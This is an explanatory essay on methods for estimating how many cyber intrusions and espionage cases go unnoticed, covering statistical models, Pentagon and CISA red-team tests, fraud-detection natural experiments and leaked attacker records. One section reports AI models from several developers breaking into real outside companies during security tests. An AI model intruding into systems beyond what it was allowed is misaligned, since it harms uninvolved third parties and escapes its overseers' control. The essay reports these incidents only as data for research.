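Bellert and colleagues designed their 2026 method to work without a list of investigations and to correct for how recorded cases differ from unrecorded ones. They applied it to cybercrime against companies in the Swiss cantons of St Gallen and Zug. Their paper is explicitly a preliminary version, and Bellert's staff page at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, *Dr. Nicole Bellert*, listed no later version at the end of October 2026.

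The team treated each company in each month as one observation. The probability that police recorded a cybercrime against the company is

Pr(R = 1) = Φ(c + φZ + ηP) × Φ(d + ξW + αP)

Φ is the bell-curve function that turns a score into a probability. The first factor is the chance that the company suffers a crime, and the second is the chance that the crime reaches police records. Z is the instrument for victimization, and W is the one for reporting. P is 1 if police recorded a crime against the same company in the previous 12 months, which may affect both chances. The other six letters are unknown numbers that a computer estimates.

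If p is the first factor and q the second, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ln L = Σ ln(p × q) over months with a record + Σ ln(1 − p × q) over months without one

The computer searches for the six numbers that make this sum as large as possible. Averaging p over all companies and months then gives the estimated crime rate, including crimes that police never heard about. The method assumes that police never record a crime that did not happen.

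The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so the team ran it from 20 random starting points. They first tried it on a simulated population of one million, in which 72.1% had suffered a crime. Nine of the 20 runs reached the best solution, which put the share at 72.7%. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions are true. But the simulation was much easier than the real task, since it had valid instruments by design and about 60% of its population had a recorded crime, compared with 0.03% or less in the Swiss data.

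The police supplied records of 1,285 incidents from St Gallen for 2016 to 2023 and 360 from Zug for 2016 to 2024. The researchers matched these with a commercial database of all companies registered in each canton, on average about 38,000 in St Gallen and 37,000 in Zug. This gave them nearly 3.7 million monthly observations for St Gallen and 4.0 million for Zug.

Each instrument is a points score. For victimization, a company gets one point if it is a retailer and another if it sells online, because fraudsters often target such firms. Every company also gets a point for months when the pandemic kept much of the workforce at home. A second version of the model adds a point for having at least 50 employees and another for having at least 250.

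In the score for reporting, a company gets one point for being a limited company and another for being listed on a stock exchange, since both bring disclosure duties. It gets further points once the EU's 2018 rules on network security and Switzerland's revised data protection law of September 2023 are in force. It loses a point if it appears to be only a "virtual office" and gains one if it is registered in a different canton from the one where it reported the crime. Adding the points assumes that very different factors have equal effects, such as that a stock exchange listing affects reporting as much as the new data protection law.

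The first version of the model estimates that 17.9% of companies in St Gallen and 9.8% in Zug suffered a cybercrime in an average month. With firm size included, the estimates are 10.8% and 2.4%. The implied dark rates all exceed 99.5%. The paper's introduction gives ranges of 9.8% to 17.9% for St Gallen and 2.4% to 10.8% for Zug, but its detailed results show that the first range covers both cantons in the first version of the model, and the second covers both in the version with firm size.

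In St Gallen, a rate of 17.9% means nearly 6,900 victimized companies a month, while police recorded about 13 incidents a month. If each month's victims were selected at random, about 90% of companies would suffer a crime within a year. The coefficients also imply that about 79% of online shops were victims in each month of the pandemic home-working period. These figures seem far too high for offences that a company would consider reporting to the police, though they might be believable if every phishing email counted as a crime.

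### How much the result depends on the instruments

Bellert and colleagues regard the similar results across their specifications as initial support for the method, but the appendix contains other specifications with quite different results. One of them is the first version without the point for companies registered elsewhere. The paper gives no average rate for it, but the published coefficients and the mix of companies imply the figures in the last row of this table.

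| Share of companies victimized per month | St Gallen | Zug |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by police | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| First version | 17.9% | 9.8% |
| With firm size added | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| First version without the point for registration elsewhere | about 3% | about 0.02% |

In Zug, removing one component of one instrument lowers the estimated number of cybercrimes against companies by a factor of several hundred. Police would then have recorded more than 40% of these crimes, and the dark rate would be below 60% instead of 99.9%.

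That ingredient is also the most doubtful. The researchers wanted to compare victims with all companies that do business in a canton, but had no such data. They used the companies registered there and added only those outside companies that had reported a crime. In St Gallen, outside companies make up 0.7% of the observations and 74% of the incidents, so their recorded rate is more than 400 times that of local companies. Much of this difference must come from how the sample was put together, but the model treats it as a difference in willingness to report.

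The results are fragile partly because the estimated level depends on the shape of the probit curve. For a company in Zug with no recent police record, the first version implies that one point on the victimization score multiplies the risk by about 2.5 and a second point by about 2.0. Without the point for registration elsewhere, the multiples are 2.1 and 2.0. One of these patterns corresponds to a monthly rate near 10% and the other to one near 0.02%. It is hard to see how 360 incidents, only about 24 of them at online shops, could reliably distinguish between them.

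The team also tested whether each instrument affects only the outcome it is supposed to affect. If it does, the test statistic should usually be below 6.63. In seven of the eight tests on the Swiss data, it was between 29 and 145. The team acknowledges that the assumption may not hold and advises caution, but that warning seems too weak for failures this large.

The second version can go wrong on firm size, because it assumes that large companies suffer more crime but are no more likely than small ones to report it. Meurs and colleagues cite Statistics Netherlands figures for 2021 and 2022 showing that 25% of small companies hit by ransomware went to the police, compared with 43% of medium-sized companies and 48% of large ones. Large companies would therefore appear in police records almost twice as often as small ones even if criminals attacked both equally often, and the Swiss model would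 attribute the whole difference to victimization. The German survey of manufacturers found that large firms are also more likely to have early-warning systems that reveal an intruder, so size may matter even more for espionage.

The reporting instrument has the opposite weakness. Limited companies account for 77% of the incidents in St Gallen but 34% of registered companies. Some of this gap may reflect disclosure duties, as the model assumes. But limited companies are probably also larger and richer on average than sole traders, which would make them better targets. A stock exchange listing has the same problem.

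Good management could also affect both outcomes, by preventing some crimes and encouraging staff to report the rest. Bellert and colleagues expect the variable for earlier police records to adjust for such differences. It equals 1 in only about 0.2% of the observations in St Gallen and 0.1% in Zug, so it can't account for much of the difference among companies that have never reported anything.

Even if these estimates were reliable, they would provide little information about spying, because the incidents are mostly fraud. Fraud and computer fraud made up 70% of the digital offences that Swiss police recorded in 2023, including those against individuals. Unauthorized obtaining of data, the category closest to espionage, made up 4%. The second equation combines awareness, reporting and recording in one number. For fraud, that number presumably depends mostly on reporting, since a company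 that pays a forged invoice, for example, usually finds out when the real supplier asks for its money.

This also gives a rough check on the result. If nearly all victims of fraud find out, the first version implies that police recorded the crime for fewer than one in 500 victims in St Gallen. Reporting rates from other sources are also low, but higher than this. Bellert and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice estimate that victims report 15% of cyber incidents. If that share applied in St Gallen and police recorded every report, about 0.2% of companies would be victims each month. This is only a guess based on a US figure, but it seems more plausible for serious incidents than 10.8% or 17.9%.

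The Swiss study is therefore more useful as a statement of the problem than as a measurement. It shows what researchers would need to estimate hidden crime without asking victims. The team has published its simulation code, so others can test better instruments.

### Finding instruments for state intrusions

For espionage, one instrument would have to change how often foreign intelligence services break into firms without changing the chance that anyone notices. Bellert and colleagues suggest that a firm's research intensity or the sensitivity of its information could help explain which firms become victims of cybercrime. Both would surely help predict spying, but neither is a good instrument, because a firm with valuable secrets also has more reason to watch its network.

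A change in the attacker's priorities is a more promising instrument. Suppose a government announces that it wants a domestic industry in some type of chip. Its intelligence services may then target foreign makers of that chip more than makers of other chips, while all of these firms go on monitoring their networks as before. But counterintelligence agencies read the same announcement and warn the firms, so the instrument would work only until the firms react. A diplomatic crisis would have the same drawback, and the reaction would probably come sooner.

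Using public holidays in the attacker's country might avoid this. If the operators are government employees who take the week off, fewer intrusions should begin that week, while the victims' security staff will mostly be working normally. But an intrusion can last for months, and company records often show when it was discovered, not when it began. Investigators can sometimes work out the starting date, though only for intrusions they have found. This method also can't distinguish one state's spies from criminals in the same country who take the same week off.

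Instruments for detection are somewhat easier to find, and new reporting duties are the obvious candidates. The United States has required listed companies to disclose major cybersecurity breaches since 2023, and Switzerland has required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks since April 2025. Such laws plausibly leave offending unchanged, because a foreign service probably doesn't choose its targets by whether they must file a report afterwards.

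But a reporting law mainly affects cases that the victim knows about. If it doubled the reporting rate, the number of reports would double whatever the awareness rate was. To learn about the awareness rate, researchers need a change in how hard people look for intruders. A sudden increase in scrutiny could work if the spies do not expect it.

Any such model would also have very few cases. Zug's 360 incidents were too few to give a stable estimate, and a country the size of Switzerland is unlikely to record that many confirmed state intrusions in nine years. Researchers could pool data from several countries, but the countries would have to agree on what to count, and researchers would have to model differences in their reporting laws.

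The example of the two inspectors illustrates the most serious difficulty. Suppose half of all intrusions come from a service so skilled that nobody ever catches it, and that this share is the same for every type of firm and in every year. Every category will then have half the recorded cases it otherwise would, so the ratios between categories will not change. Instruments that reveal only ratios cannot expose such a service, and a probit can do so only if its curve happens to be exactly right. Levitt could use murder as a fixed point because police find out about nearly all murders. For espionage, researchers would need a group of intrusions whose number they know without relying on detection.

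## Measuring detection with known intrusions and sudden scrutiny, 1990s to today

Security testers who break into a network know about the intrusion even if the defenders don't. By breaking in many times, they can measure the share of intrusions that defenders notice, without a victim survey or a statistical model. The US Defense Department did this on a large scale in the 1990s. Economists have also learned about hidden offences by studying what came to light when people suddenly searched one group of companies much harder than the rest.

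### The Pentagon's tests

In 1992, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which was responsible for defending the Pentagon's computer systems, began testing them by attacking military sites over the Internet. It recorded how many attacks succeeded, how many of the successful ones the site detected, and how many of the detected ones the site reported to DISA. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reported the totals to Congress in *Information Security* (1996).

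| Stage | Share of previous stage | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by DISA's testers | | 38,000 |
| Testers got in | 65% | 24,700 |
| Site detected the intrusion | 4% | 988 |
| Site reported it to DISA | 27% | 267 |

The awareness rate was therefore 4% and the reporting rate 27%. About 1.1% of the successful intrusions led to a report, so the dark rate was 98.9%.

As in the earlier example of 1,000 intrusions, even a perfect victimization survey would have missed most cases. It would have found 988 intrusions, and comparing those with the 267 reports would have put the dark rate at 73%.

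The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Security in Cyberspace* (1996) gives similar results from a smaller set of DISA figures. Testers penetrated 18,200 systems, administrators detected 5% of the intrusions, and 27% of those who detected one reported it. The two sets probably overlap, so neither independently confirms the other.

The low reporting rate has fairly ordinary explanations. The department did not require sites to report attacks, and security staff told the Senate investigators that reporting a break-in could reflect badly on their work. GAO also cites an Air Force survey in which 325 of 709 system administrators did not know the procedures for reporting an attack.

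With 24,700 intrusions, chance alone can hardly explain the 4%. The choice of sites is a bigger concern, because DISA tested only installations that asked for a test, some of them several times, and by March 1996 the tests had covered less than 1% of the department's systems. A commander who requests a test may take security more seriously than most, or may already suspect that the site is weak, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

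The testers also used methods widely available on the Internet, against weaknesses DISA had already publicized. Sites would presumably have noticed even fewer intrusions by a foreign service using its own methods.

### From 559 reports to 250,000 attacks

Military installations reported 53 attacks in 1992, 115 in 1993, 255 in 1994 and 559 in 1995. DISA estimated that the true number for 1995 might be as high as 250,000. It used a benchmark multiplier based on its estimate of the share of attacks that sites reported.

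The sources disagree about that share. GAO wrote that about 1 in 150 successful test attacks drew a response, but 267 out of 24,700 is 1 in 93. The ratio is roughly 1 in 150 only if the 13,300 failed attacks are included. Multiplying the 559 reports by either 93 or 150 gives far fewer than 250,000 attacks. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, a Pentagon spokesman later said that DISA had received about 500 reports, believed these were only 0.2% of all intrusions, and multiplied by 500. *Defensive Information Warfare* cites a DISA study in which victims noticed 1 attack in 20 and apparently reported 1 in 20 of those, or 1 in 400 overall.

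| Assumption | Attacks per report | Estimate from 559 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Successful test attacks only | 93 | 52,000 |
| All test attacks | 142 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 20 noticed, 1 in 20 of those reported | 400 | 224,000 |
| 0.2% reported | 500 | 280,000 |

The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest, although all four start from the same reports.

The estimates also count different things. The 52,000 would be successful intrusions, while DISA's 250,000 included failed attempts and people only looking for information about a system. Officials at one Air Force base told GAO they saw 3,000 to 4,000 attempts to access information every month. If all of these were counted as attacks, about six such bases could account for 250,000 a year.

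Kevin Ziese, who had led the investigation of a well-known 1994 intrusion at an Air Force laboratory, called the 250,000 figure bogus. He said the original reports included mistakes by legitimate users and harmless requests for information. The estimate used a multiplier of 500, so each mistaken report added 500 imaginary attacks. DISA's tests could not correct for this because every test attack was real. In survey terms, the tests measured sensitivity but not specificity.

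The multiplier also assumes that sites notice real intruders as often as they notice testers. One investigator told the Senate staff that "we are only catching the bottom of the food chain". If so, the estimate of successful intrusions would be too low.

The Air Force had meanwhile begun to install software that compared activity on its networks with known signs of hacking. In 1995 the software found 2,332 incidents at 23 bases, more than four times as many as the whole Defense Department officially reported that year. An "incident" may cover more than a reported attack, but better monitoring clearly increased the count by a large amount.

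### What defenders notice today

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian agencies and essential services, runs similar tests with a "red team" of staff who imitate real attackers. It publishes detailed accounts of some tests, though these describe individual organizations and don't give an overall detection rate.

CISA (2023) considered one organization's security mature, yet the organization never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. CISA (2024) found that a federal agency's controls were insufficient to prevent and detect malicious activity, and that its staff did not collect, keep or analyse logs effectively. Another organization, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, found evidence of the team's early activity but did not act on it promptly.

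The newest results, published in August 2026, come from two tests the agency ran at the same time. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the red team used nearly identical methods against a water utility and a government services organization, and eventually gained full control of both networks.

The water utility's security staff noticed the first entry and isolated the affected computers within minutes. The agency then let the team continue from inside the network, as if the entry had succeeded. According to GRC Report, the staff also caught some of the later activity.

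Accounts of the other organization differ. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the organization did not know about the intrusion until the agency told it. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that it received alerts but largely allowed the attack to continue. These accounts could both be true if monitoring software raised an alert that nobody recognized as a sign of an intrusion. The organization would then still count as unaware when calculating the awareness rate.

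Because the methods were similar, most of the difference between the two results probably came from the defenders. A single awareness rate for all firms would hide this variation, and survey reports would come mostly from firms that are good at noticing intrusions.

Only the water utility, one of the five organizations tested, clearly recognized the intrusion and responded at once. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from below 1% to 72%. They are not, because the agency presumably writes up the tests that offer useful lessons, and both organizations in the 2026 tests had asked to take part. These cases show that a well-defended organization can miss an intruder completely, but not how often this happens. An annual count of all the agency's tests, and of how many the defenders noticed, would be much more useful for estimating that.

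### Companies that AI models entered by mistake

In 2026, several companies became test subjects without their consent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

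These incidents have advantages over ordinary tests of awareness. The victims had not volunteered, and nobody had warned their managers. An AI developer can also establish from its own records that an intrusion took place, without relying on the victim.

It remains unclear how many of these companies had noticed the intrusion before a developer told them. To find out, each developer would need to ask the companies what they had seen, when, and whether they had recognized it as an intrusion. The answers should come with evidence from the time, such as an internal alert or a support ticket, because people who have just learned of a break-in may wrongly remember having recognized an earlier odd event as a sign of it.

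The developers would also have to count only the intrusions they found in their own records. If a developer learned of an intrusion because the victim complained, that victim had already noticed it, so including such cases would make the awareness rate too high.

Even complete answers would leave a wide range of possible awareness rates. Counting one victim per incident, Anthropic's four incidents, Google's three and Meta's one give eight victims. With a 95% confidence interval, the awareness rate could be as high as 37% if none of the eight had noticed, and anywhere from 16% to 84% if four had. The eight incidents are also less informative than eight separate burglaries, because the same model may behave similarly each time.

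The models were probably easier to notice than a foreign service would be. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, whereas a spy tries to stay hidden. If most of the eight companies had missed an intruder that wasn't hiding, that would suggest they were likely to miss a spy too.

### How closely test teams resemble intelligence services

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, doubts that the department's red teams are as good as the services they imitate. In the 2019 fiscal year, its *Cyber Assessments* described a widening gap between the abilities of the red teams and those of hostile states. In 2022, DOT&E wrote that a lack of resources and staff still limited its ability to portray such attackers, and in 2023 it again called for more red team resources. Another DOT&E assessment found that red teams were having more trouble getting into networks or keeping their access,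 but estimated that defences were not improving faster than attackers.

A less skilled team is presumably easier to notice, so tests should overstate how often defenders notice a state service over the same period. But the periods usually differ. Testers work to a deadline, and the CISA team of 2023 ran out of time before it could enter a second sensitive system as planned. Spies may stay for years, which gives the victim more chances to notice them.

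Suppose a defender has a 4% chance each month of noticing an intruder. The chance of noticing within a year is

1 − 0.96¹² = 39%

and within three years it is 77%. A one-month test that found an awareness rate of 4% would badly understate how many of these intrusions the defender eventually discovers. This calculation assumes that every month brings a fresh chance. If the defender has no monitoring on the part of the network where the intruder is working, the third year will probably be no better than the first month.

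Spies may also leave more evidence than testers, because they have to copy the files, whereas a tester only has to prove that a theft is possible. On the other hand, some testers deliberately become more conspicuous near the end of a test to see whether anyone reacts. The organization that missed the 2023 team even when it did this would have been very unlikely to notice an intelligence service trying to stay hidden.

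A test therefore gives a reasonable upper limit on how often a particular organization would notice a skilled intelligence service within a similar period. It doesn't give the awareness rate across all organizations and intrusions, which depends on whom the services target, how long they stay and how many are highly skilled.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Because researchers cannot stage corporate fraud to see who notices it, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen after the late-2001 scandal at its client Enron, an American energy company. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists, investors and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for similar frauds.

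About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen as their auditor in 2001. Dyck and colleagues compared frauds that came to light at these companies after 30 November 2001 with those at other companies, counting only frauds that had begun before that date. Nobody had expected the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients, so it could not have deterred those frauds.

Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, d the normal detection rate and s the detection rate under scrutiny. If f is the same in both groups, then

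normal discovery rate = f × d

discovery rate under scrutiny = f × s

Dividing the first equation by the second removes f:

d / s = normal discovery rate / discovery rate under scrutiny

Since s cannot exceed 100%, the normal detection rate d is at most the normal discovery rate divided by the discovery rate under scrutiny.

Suppose fraud comes to light at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of companies under scrutiny. If the scrutiny uncovers every fraud, 3% of companies are committing fraud and the normal detection rate is one third. If it uncovers only half, 6% are committing fraud and the normal rate is one sixth.

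Dyck and colleagues accept a limit instead of an exact answer, so their method doesn't need the bell curve or fixed point that the models with instruments do.

Alexander Dyck summarized the result in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*: former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as other companies. The estimated detection rate depended on the type of offence:

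| Type of offence | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud detected by auditors | 29% |
| Restatements of accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 47% |
| Cases leading to enforcement by the US securities regulator | 52% |

The team's best estimate of the detection rate, based on the first two rows, was 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). Combined with the frauds that came to light, this implies that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

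The higher rates lower down the table don't necessarily mean those offences are easier to detect in normal times. A new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not, for example, a secret agreement to fix prices. If the extra scrutiny worked less well for a type of offence, the two groups' discovery rates would be closer and the limit would be higher.

### When the two groups differ

The rule fails if Andersen's clients committed more fraud than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared 483 Andersen clients with 1,792 other large companies from 1998 to 2000, using eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounts. Andersen's clients did not score significantly worse on any of them.

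Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Auditors caught fraud at 1.9% of Andersen clients and 2.0% of other companies, but the rates could also be this close if Andersen's clients committed more fraud and Andersen caught a smaller share of it. Measures that don't depend on anyone catching the fraud are more convincing. One of them, which looks for patterns in published accounts that suggest possible manipulation, flagged 32% of Andersen's clients and 41% of the others.

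If offending does differ, the limit has to be multiplied by the ratio between the groups:

d ≤ (normal discovery rate / rate under scrutiny) × (offending in the scrutinized group / offending in the normal group)

If Andersen's clients had committed one and a half times as much fraud as other companies, the limit would rise from 33% to 50%.

The Enron scandal probably led people to look harder at other companies too. That extra scrutiny raises the supposedly normal discovery rate, which makes the upper limit on detection in quieter times less strict but still valid.

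False accusations are more damaging. The frauds in the study are allegations, because companies nearly always settle such cases before a verdict. Suppose that 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients faced accusations, but a third of those against Andersen's clients were unfounded. The true rates would be 1% and 2%, and the limit would be 50% instead of 33%. Dyck and colleagues reduced this risk in their data on securities suits by leaving out dismissed cases and settlements below $3 million. False accusations in searches for spies can distort estimates in the same way.

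### Searches after SolarWinds

In December 2020, the security company FireEye disclosed that intruders had used network management software from SolarWinds to get into the systems of SolarWinds customers. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Many customers searched their networks for intruders, much as new auditors had searched the books of Andersen's clients.

The intruders got in through SolarWinds' software, so its customers were more exposed to this campaign than other firms were. Researchers therefore have to apply the rule to other intrusions that the searches happened to uncover. They would count state intrusions that began before December 2020, had nothing to do with SolarWinds, and came to light during the following year.

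Suppose 40 of 2,000 SolarWinds customers found such an intrusion, compared with 10 of 2,000 similar firms that did not use the software. The discovery rates would be 2% and 0.5%, so the normal detection rate would be at most 25%. If SolarWinds customers were twice as likely to have such an intrusion, perhaps because their larger networks or government contracts attracted spies, the limit would be 50%.

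The result also depends on how widely the customers searched. A firm that looked only for published signs of the SolarWinds campaign would probably have missed an unrelated intruder. If such narrow searches had found only 12 unrelated intrusions instead of 40, the limit would be 83%, which would be almost useless. CISA found a related weakness at the federal agency it tested, where a focus on known signs of attack made other methods harder to detect.

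For these reasons, the searches can't yet produce a real estimate. Researchers would need to know which customers searched, including those that found nothing, how thoroughly they searched, and how far back their logs went. They would also need the same details for a comparison group of firms, and the start date and likely perpetrator of every intrusion found. Firms have little reason to publish any of this. Where logs no longer exist, even a willing firm could not say whether an intruder had been there.

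Researchers could more easily estimate what share of the SolarWinds campaign's victims had recognized the intrusion before it was disclosed. They could divide the number of victims that had recognized it by the total number known afterwards. If three of 100 known victims had done so, the share would be at most 3%, because any victims still unknown would only lower it. The three would need to show records from before December 2020, since it is easy to claim afterwards that an odd login had looked suspicious.

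That figure would describe one campaign, however many victims it had. The victims also did not discover the intruders independently, because the others learned what to look for from one company's disclosure. If ten campaigns each entered 100 organizations and only one campaign ever came to light, all of its victims might eventually learn about it, but the other 900 intrusions would remain hidden. The exposed campaign would give no evidence that the other nine existed.

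Exposed campaigns are also likely to be larger than average. If each victim has a 1% chance of noticing the intrusion and reports it publicly when it does, a campaign against 100 organizations has a 63% chance of exposure, compared with 5% for a campaign against five. The SolarWinds case may therefore be a poor guide to an intelligence service that targets only a handful of chip companies for their designs.

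A government could get better data by choosing at random which firms to search. Suppose 1,000 technology firms agree to take part, and investigators search half of them thoroughly. If they find state intrusions at 25 of these 500 firms, while five of the other 500 discover one themselves in the same period, the normal detection rate is at most 20%. Random selection would make the two groups equally attractive to spies on average, which was the hardest condition to establish for Andersen's clients. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% limit would run from about 8% to 52%. The search would also miss any intelligence service whose traces the investigators could not recognize, so the true detection rate could be far below the limit.

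## Victims told by others and records kept by spies, 1990 to today

Victims of espionage often learn of it from the authorities, rather than reporting it to them as victims of ordinary crime do, because an agency that watches the spies can see whose networks they have entered. Official records can therefore include intrusions that a survey of firms would miss. Spies also keep records, and some of these have become public. Both kinds of record help estimate the awareness rate because someone other than the victim compiled them.

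### Notifications from the government

Federal agents told more than 3,000 US companies in 2013 that hackers had broken into their computer systems. White House officials gave this figure to industry executives, and the Press Herald reported that the government had never before revealed how often it tipped off companies. The FBI made nearly 2,000 of the notifications, in person or by phone, according to SC Magazine's *Feds tip off more than 3K companies about hacks in 2013*.

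Not all of the 3,000 companies were victims of espionage. The retailer Target, for example, lost the card and personal data of tens of millions of customers. Some companies may also have already known about the intrusion.

According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, the FBI typically identifies victims during its own investigations or from another agency's intelligence. A unit called CyWatch grades the severity of the incident, and a supervisor decides whether to notify the victim. An agent from the local field office then visits, calls or emails. Many victims do not know about the intrusion until the agent contacts them.

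A later survey could count a company that the FBI has notified, but it will still miss companies the FBI hasn't reached yet. The rules also allow agents to hold back a notification that would interfere with an investigation. Even when the FBI sends a notification, it may never reach the person who answers the survey. In one case the auditors looked at, the FBI had notified the wrong contact.

In December 2017 the FBI's tracking database, Cyber Guardian, contained 16,409 incidents and 20,803 notifications. Neither figure is a reliable count of victims. The FBI labels every organization in the database a "targeted entity" because it is not always clear whether the intruders got in. Staff also entered the same organization under different names, such as "U.S. Air Force" and "US Air Force", and at least 61 notifications were dated before the incidents they were about.

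The gaps were probably more serious than the errors. The Department of Homeland Security, which also notifies victims, appeared to leave most of its notifications out of the database. CyWatch could not read the files of especially sensitive cases, so it could not enter their victims by hand. FBI agents were supposed to label each notification request for entry, but 29 of the 31 agents interviewed did not use the label, and five had never heard of it.

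The auditors checked one national security case in detail and found that 66% of its notifications were missing from the database. If the same share were missing everywhere, the true number of notifications would be about 61,000 instead of 20,803, but that assumption would be hard to defend. The auditors had picked the case because it looked risky, and its notifications went back to 2014, when the FBI was changing databases and concentrating on criminal cases. National security cases, the ones most likely to involve foreign spies, were not fully entered until the end of 2015.

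Of 14 victims the auditors consulted, seven had received at least one notification too late, or with too little detail, to do much about the intrusion. One company heard about an intrusion nine months after it happened and had trouble finding network logs that went back that far. This is a problem for researchers too, because the logs might have shown whether anyone at the company had noticed something at the time.

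### Who tells Mandiant's clients

The most widely used figures on how often victims learn of an intrusion from others come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions for the organizations affected. Its *M-Trends 2026* reports that in 2025, 52% of these organizations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, 34% were told by an outside body such as a police force or a security company, and 14% were told by the attackers, usually in a ransom note.

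Spies don't normally demand ransoms, so the last group is best left out for espionage. Without it, outside bodies were the first to know in 34 of 86 cases, or about 40%. Mandiant reports that attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases, while outside bodies were first in only 15%. Ransomware made up 13% of all cases, which implies that outside bodies were first in about 37% of the others.

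These percentages cover only discovered intrusions that Mandiant investigated. A company that finds an intruder and deals with it on its own never becomes a client, while one that hears from the FBI may be more likely to hire an expert. If so, outsiders discovered a smaller share of all known intrusions than of Mandiant's cases. High-tech companies were the largest group of clients in 2025, at 17%, but Mandiant doesn't publish separate percentages for them or for espionage.

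The split between intrusions found by victims and those found by outsiders can't show how many remain hidden, but it does limit the share that victims could have found themselves. If victims found 60 of 100 known intrusions and outsiders told them about the other 40, victims found at most 60% of all intrusions without help. Any hidden intrusions would lower that share, to 48% if there were 125 intrusions in total and to 0.6% if there were 10,000. The limit assumes that Mandiant's cases are typical of known intrusions, and that companies listed as told by an outsider had not already noticed.

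In 2011, 94% of victims learned of the intrusion from someone else. That share fell to 38% in 2017, rose to 63% in 2022 and was 48% in 2025. The share would fall if companies became better at noticing intruders, but also if outsiders found fewer of them. The spread of ransomware raised it, because a ransom note counts as external notification. Companies found 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, but for these reasons the rise is only weak evidence that they are becoming more alert.

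Mandiant also measures how long intruders had been inside a network before discovery. The median was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outside organization did. For espionage it was 122 days. These figures again leave out intruders nobody has found.

### Servers that attackers left open

Besides police records and victim surveys, criminologists use offenders' own accounts. Since the mid-twentieth century they have asked people, often school pupils, which offences they have committed. Their answers can reveal crimes that neither the police nor the victim noticed. Researchers can't survey a foreign intelligence service, but its working records can serve a similar purpose when they become available. Spies didn't write these records for researchers, so there is less reason to expect spies to hide offences in them, though a spy may well exaggerate to impress a superior.

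Researchers found one set of records through an infected computer in the Dalai Lama's office. They traced its connections to the servers that controlled it and, by guessing file names, reached the unsecured web pages from which the intruders gave commands. *Tracking GhostNet* (2009) reports that these pages listed 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. The researchers classed 397 of them (31%) as high-value targets, including computers in embassies, foreign ministries and international organizations. The Dalai Lama's computer was also listed, which helped confirm that the list was genuine.

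There were more infected computers than victims, since Taiwan's trade promotion council alone accounted for 79 of the infections. The researchers also had to remove duplicates, because one computer in Mexico had connected from 117 different internet addresses. They sometimes had to guess how to classify a target, because the only clue was the name the owner had given the computer.

The list gives a rough upper limit on how many owners had noticed the infection, though it doesn't show which ones. In the first 12 days of March 2009, 422 of the 1,295 computers were still contacting the servers, so at most 873, or 67%, could have been cleaned up for good. The true share was probably lower, since some of those 873 may have been replaced or switched off. The average infection lasted 145 days, and the longest 660. Citizen Lab, one of the groups involved, reported in its post *Tracking GhostNet*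 that the researchers blacked out parts of the published report until those affected could be notified, which suggests that many victims did not yet know.

The security company McAfee found a similar server in March 2011. Its white paper *Revealed* identified 72 victims of a campaign it called Operation Shady RAT, including companies, the United Nations and a national Olympic team. Many more victims appeared in the logs, but there was too little information to identify them. eWeek's *Huge Shady RAT Cyber-Attack Likely Targeted 'Thousands' More Victims* (2011) reports that McAfee had known about the attacks since 2009 but not about their scale. McAfee's researchers thought there might be thousands more victims, though the logs do not establish that number.

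Most of the victims had removed the infections long before. But Dmitri Alperovitch, who led the research, called it an open question whether most had realized how serious the intrusion was or had "simply cleaned up the infected machine" (Infosecurity Magazine, *McAfee uncovers sewer of data theft campaign in Operation Shady RAT*). A technician who just deletes a suspicious program has not recognized espionage, so the case still counts as unnoticed. Counting every cleaned computer as a recognized intrusion would make the awareness rate far too high.

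Both servers were found because of what the researchers or attackers did, so the campaigns recorded on them are not a random sample. The GhostNet operators were careless with their control pages, and one of their victims let outsiders examine its computers. An intelligence service that protects its servers and deletes its logs won't appear in such research. Its victims may also be much less likely than GhostNet's to notice anything.

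### Leaked contracts and East German files

In February 2024 an unknown person posted several hundred internal files from i-Soon on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Chinese company sold hacking services to the country's police and intelligence agencies. According to The Washington Post, one spreadsheet listed 80 foreign targets that the company's hackers appeared to have breached. The files also included chat messages, contracts and product descriptions. US prosecutors charged eight of the company's employees in March 2025.

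The leak gives a count for only one contractor, and it is unclear how many of the 80 organizations knew of a breach before the leak. Some of the listed breaches may have been minor or invented, since a company selling stolen data has an incentive to overstate what it can deliver. The list may also omit targets, because whoever posted the files chose what to include, perhaps to embarrass the company. To use the list, researchers would have to look for traces of the intrusion at each organization, which becomes harder as old logs disappear.

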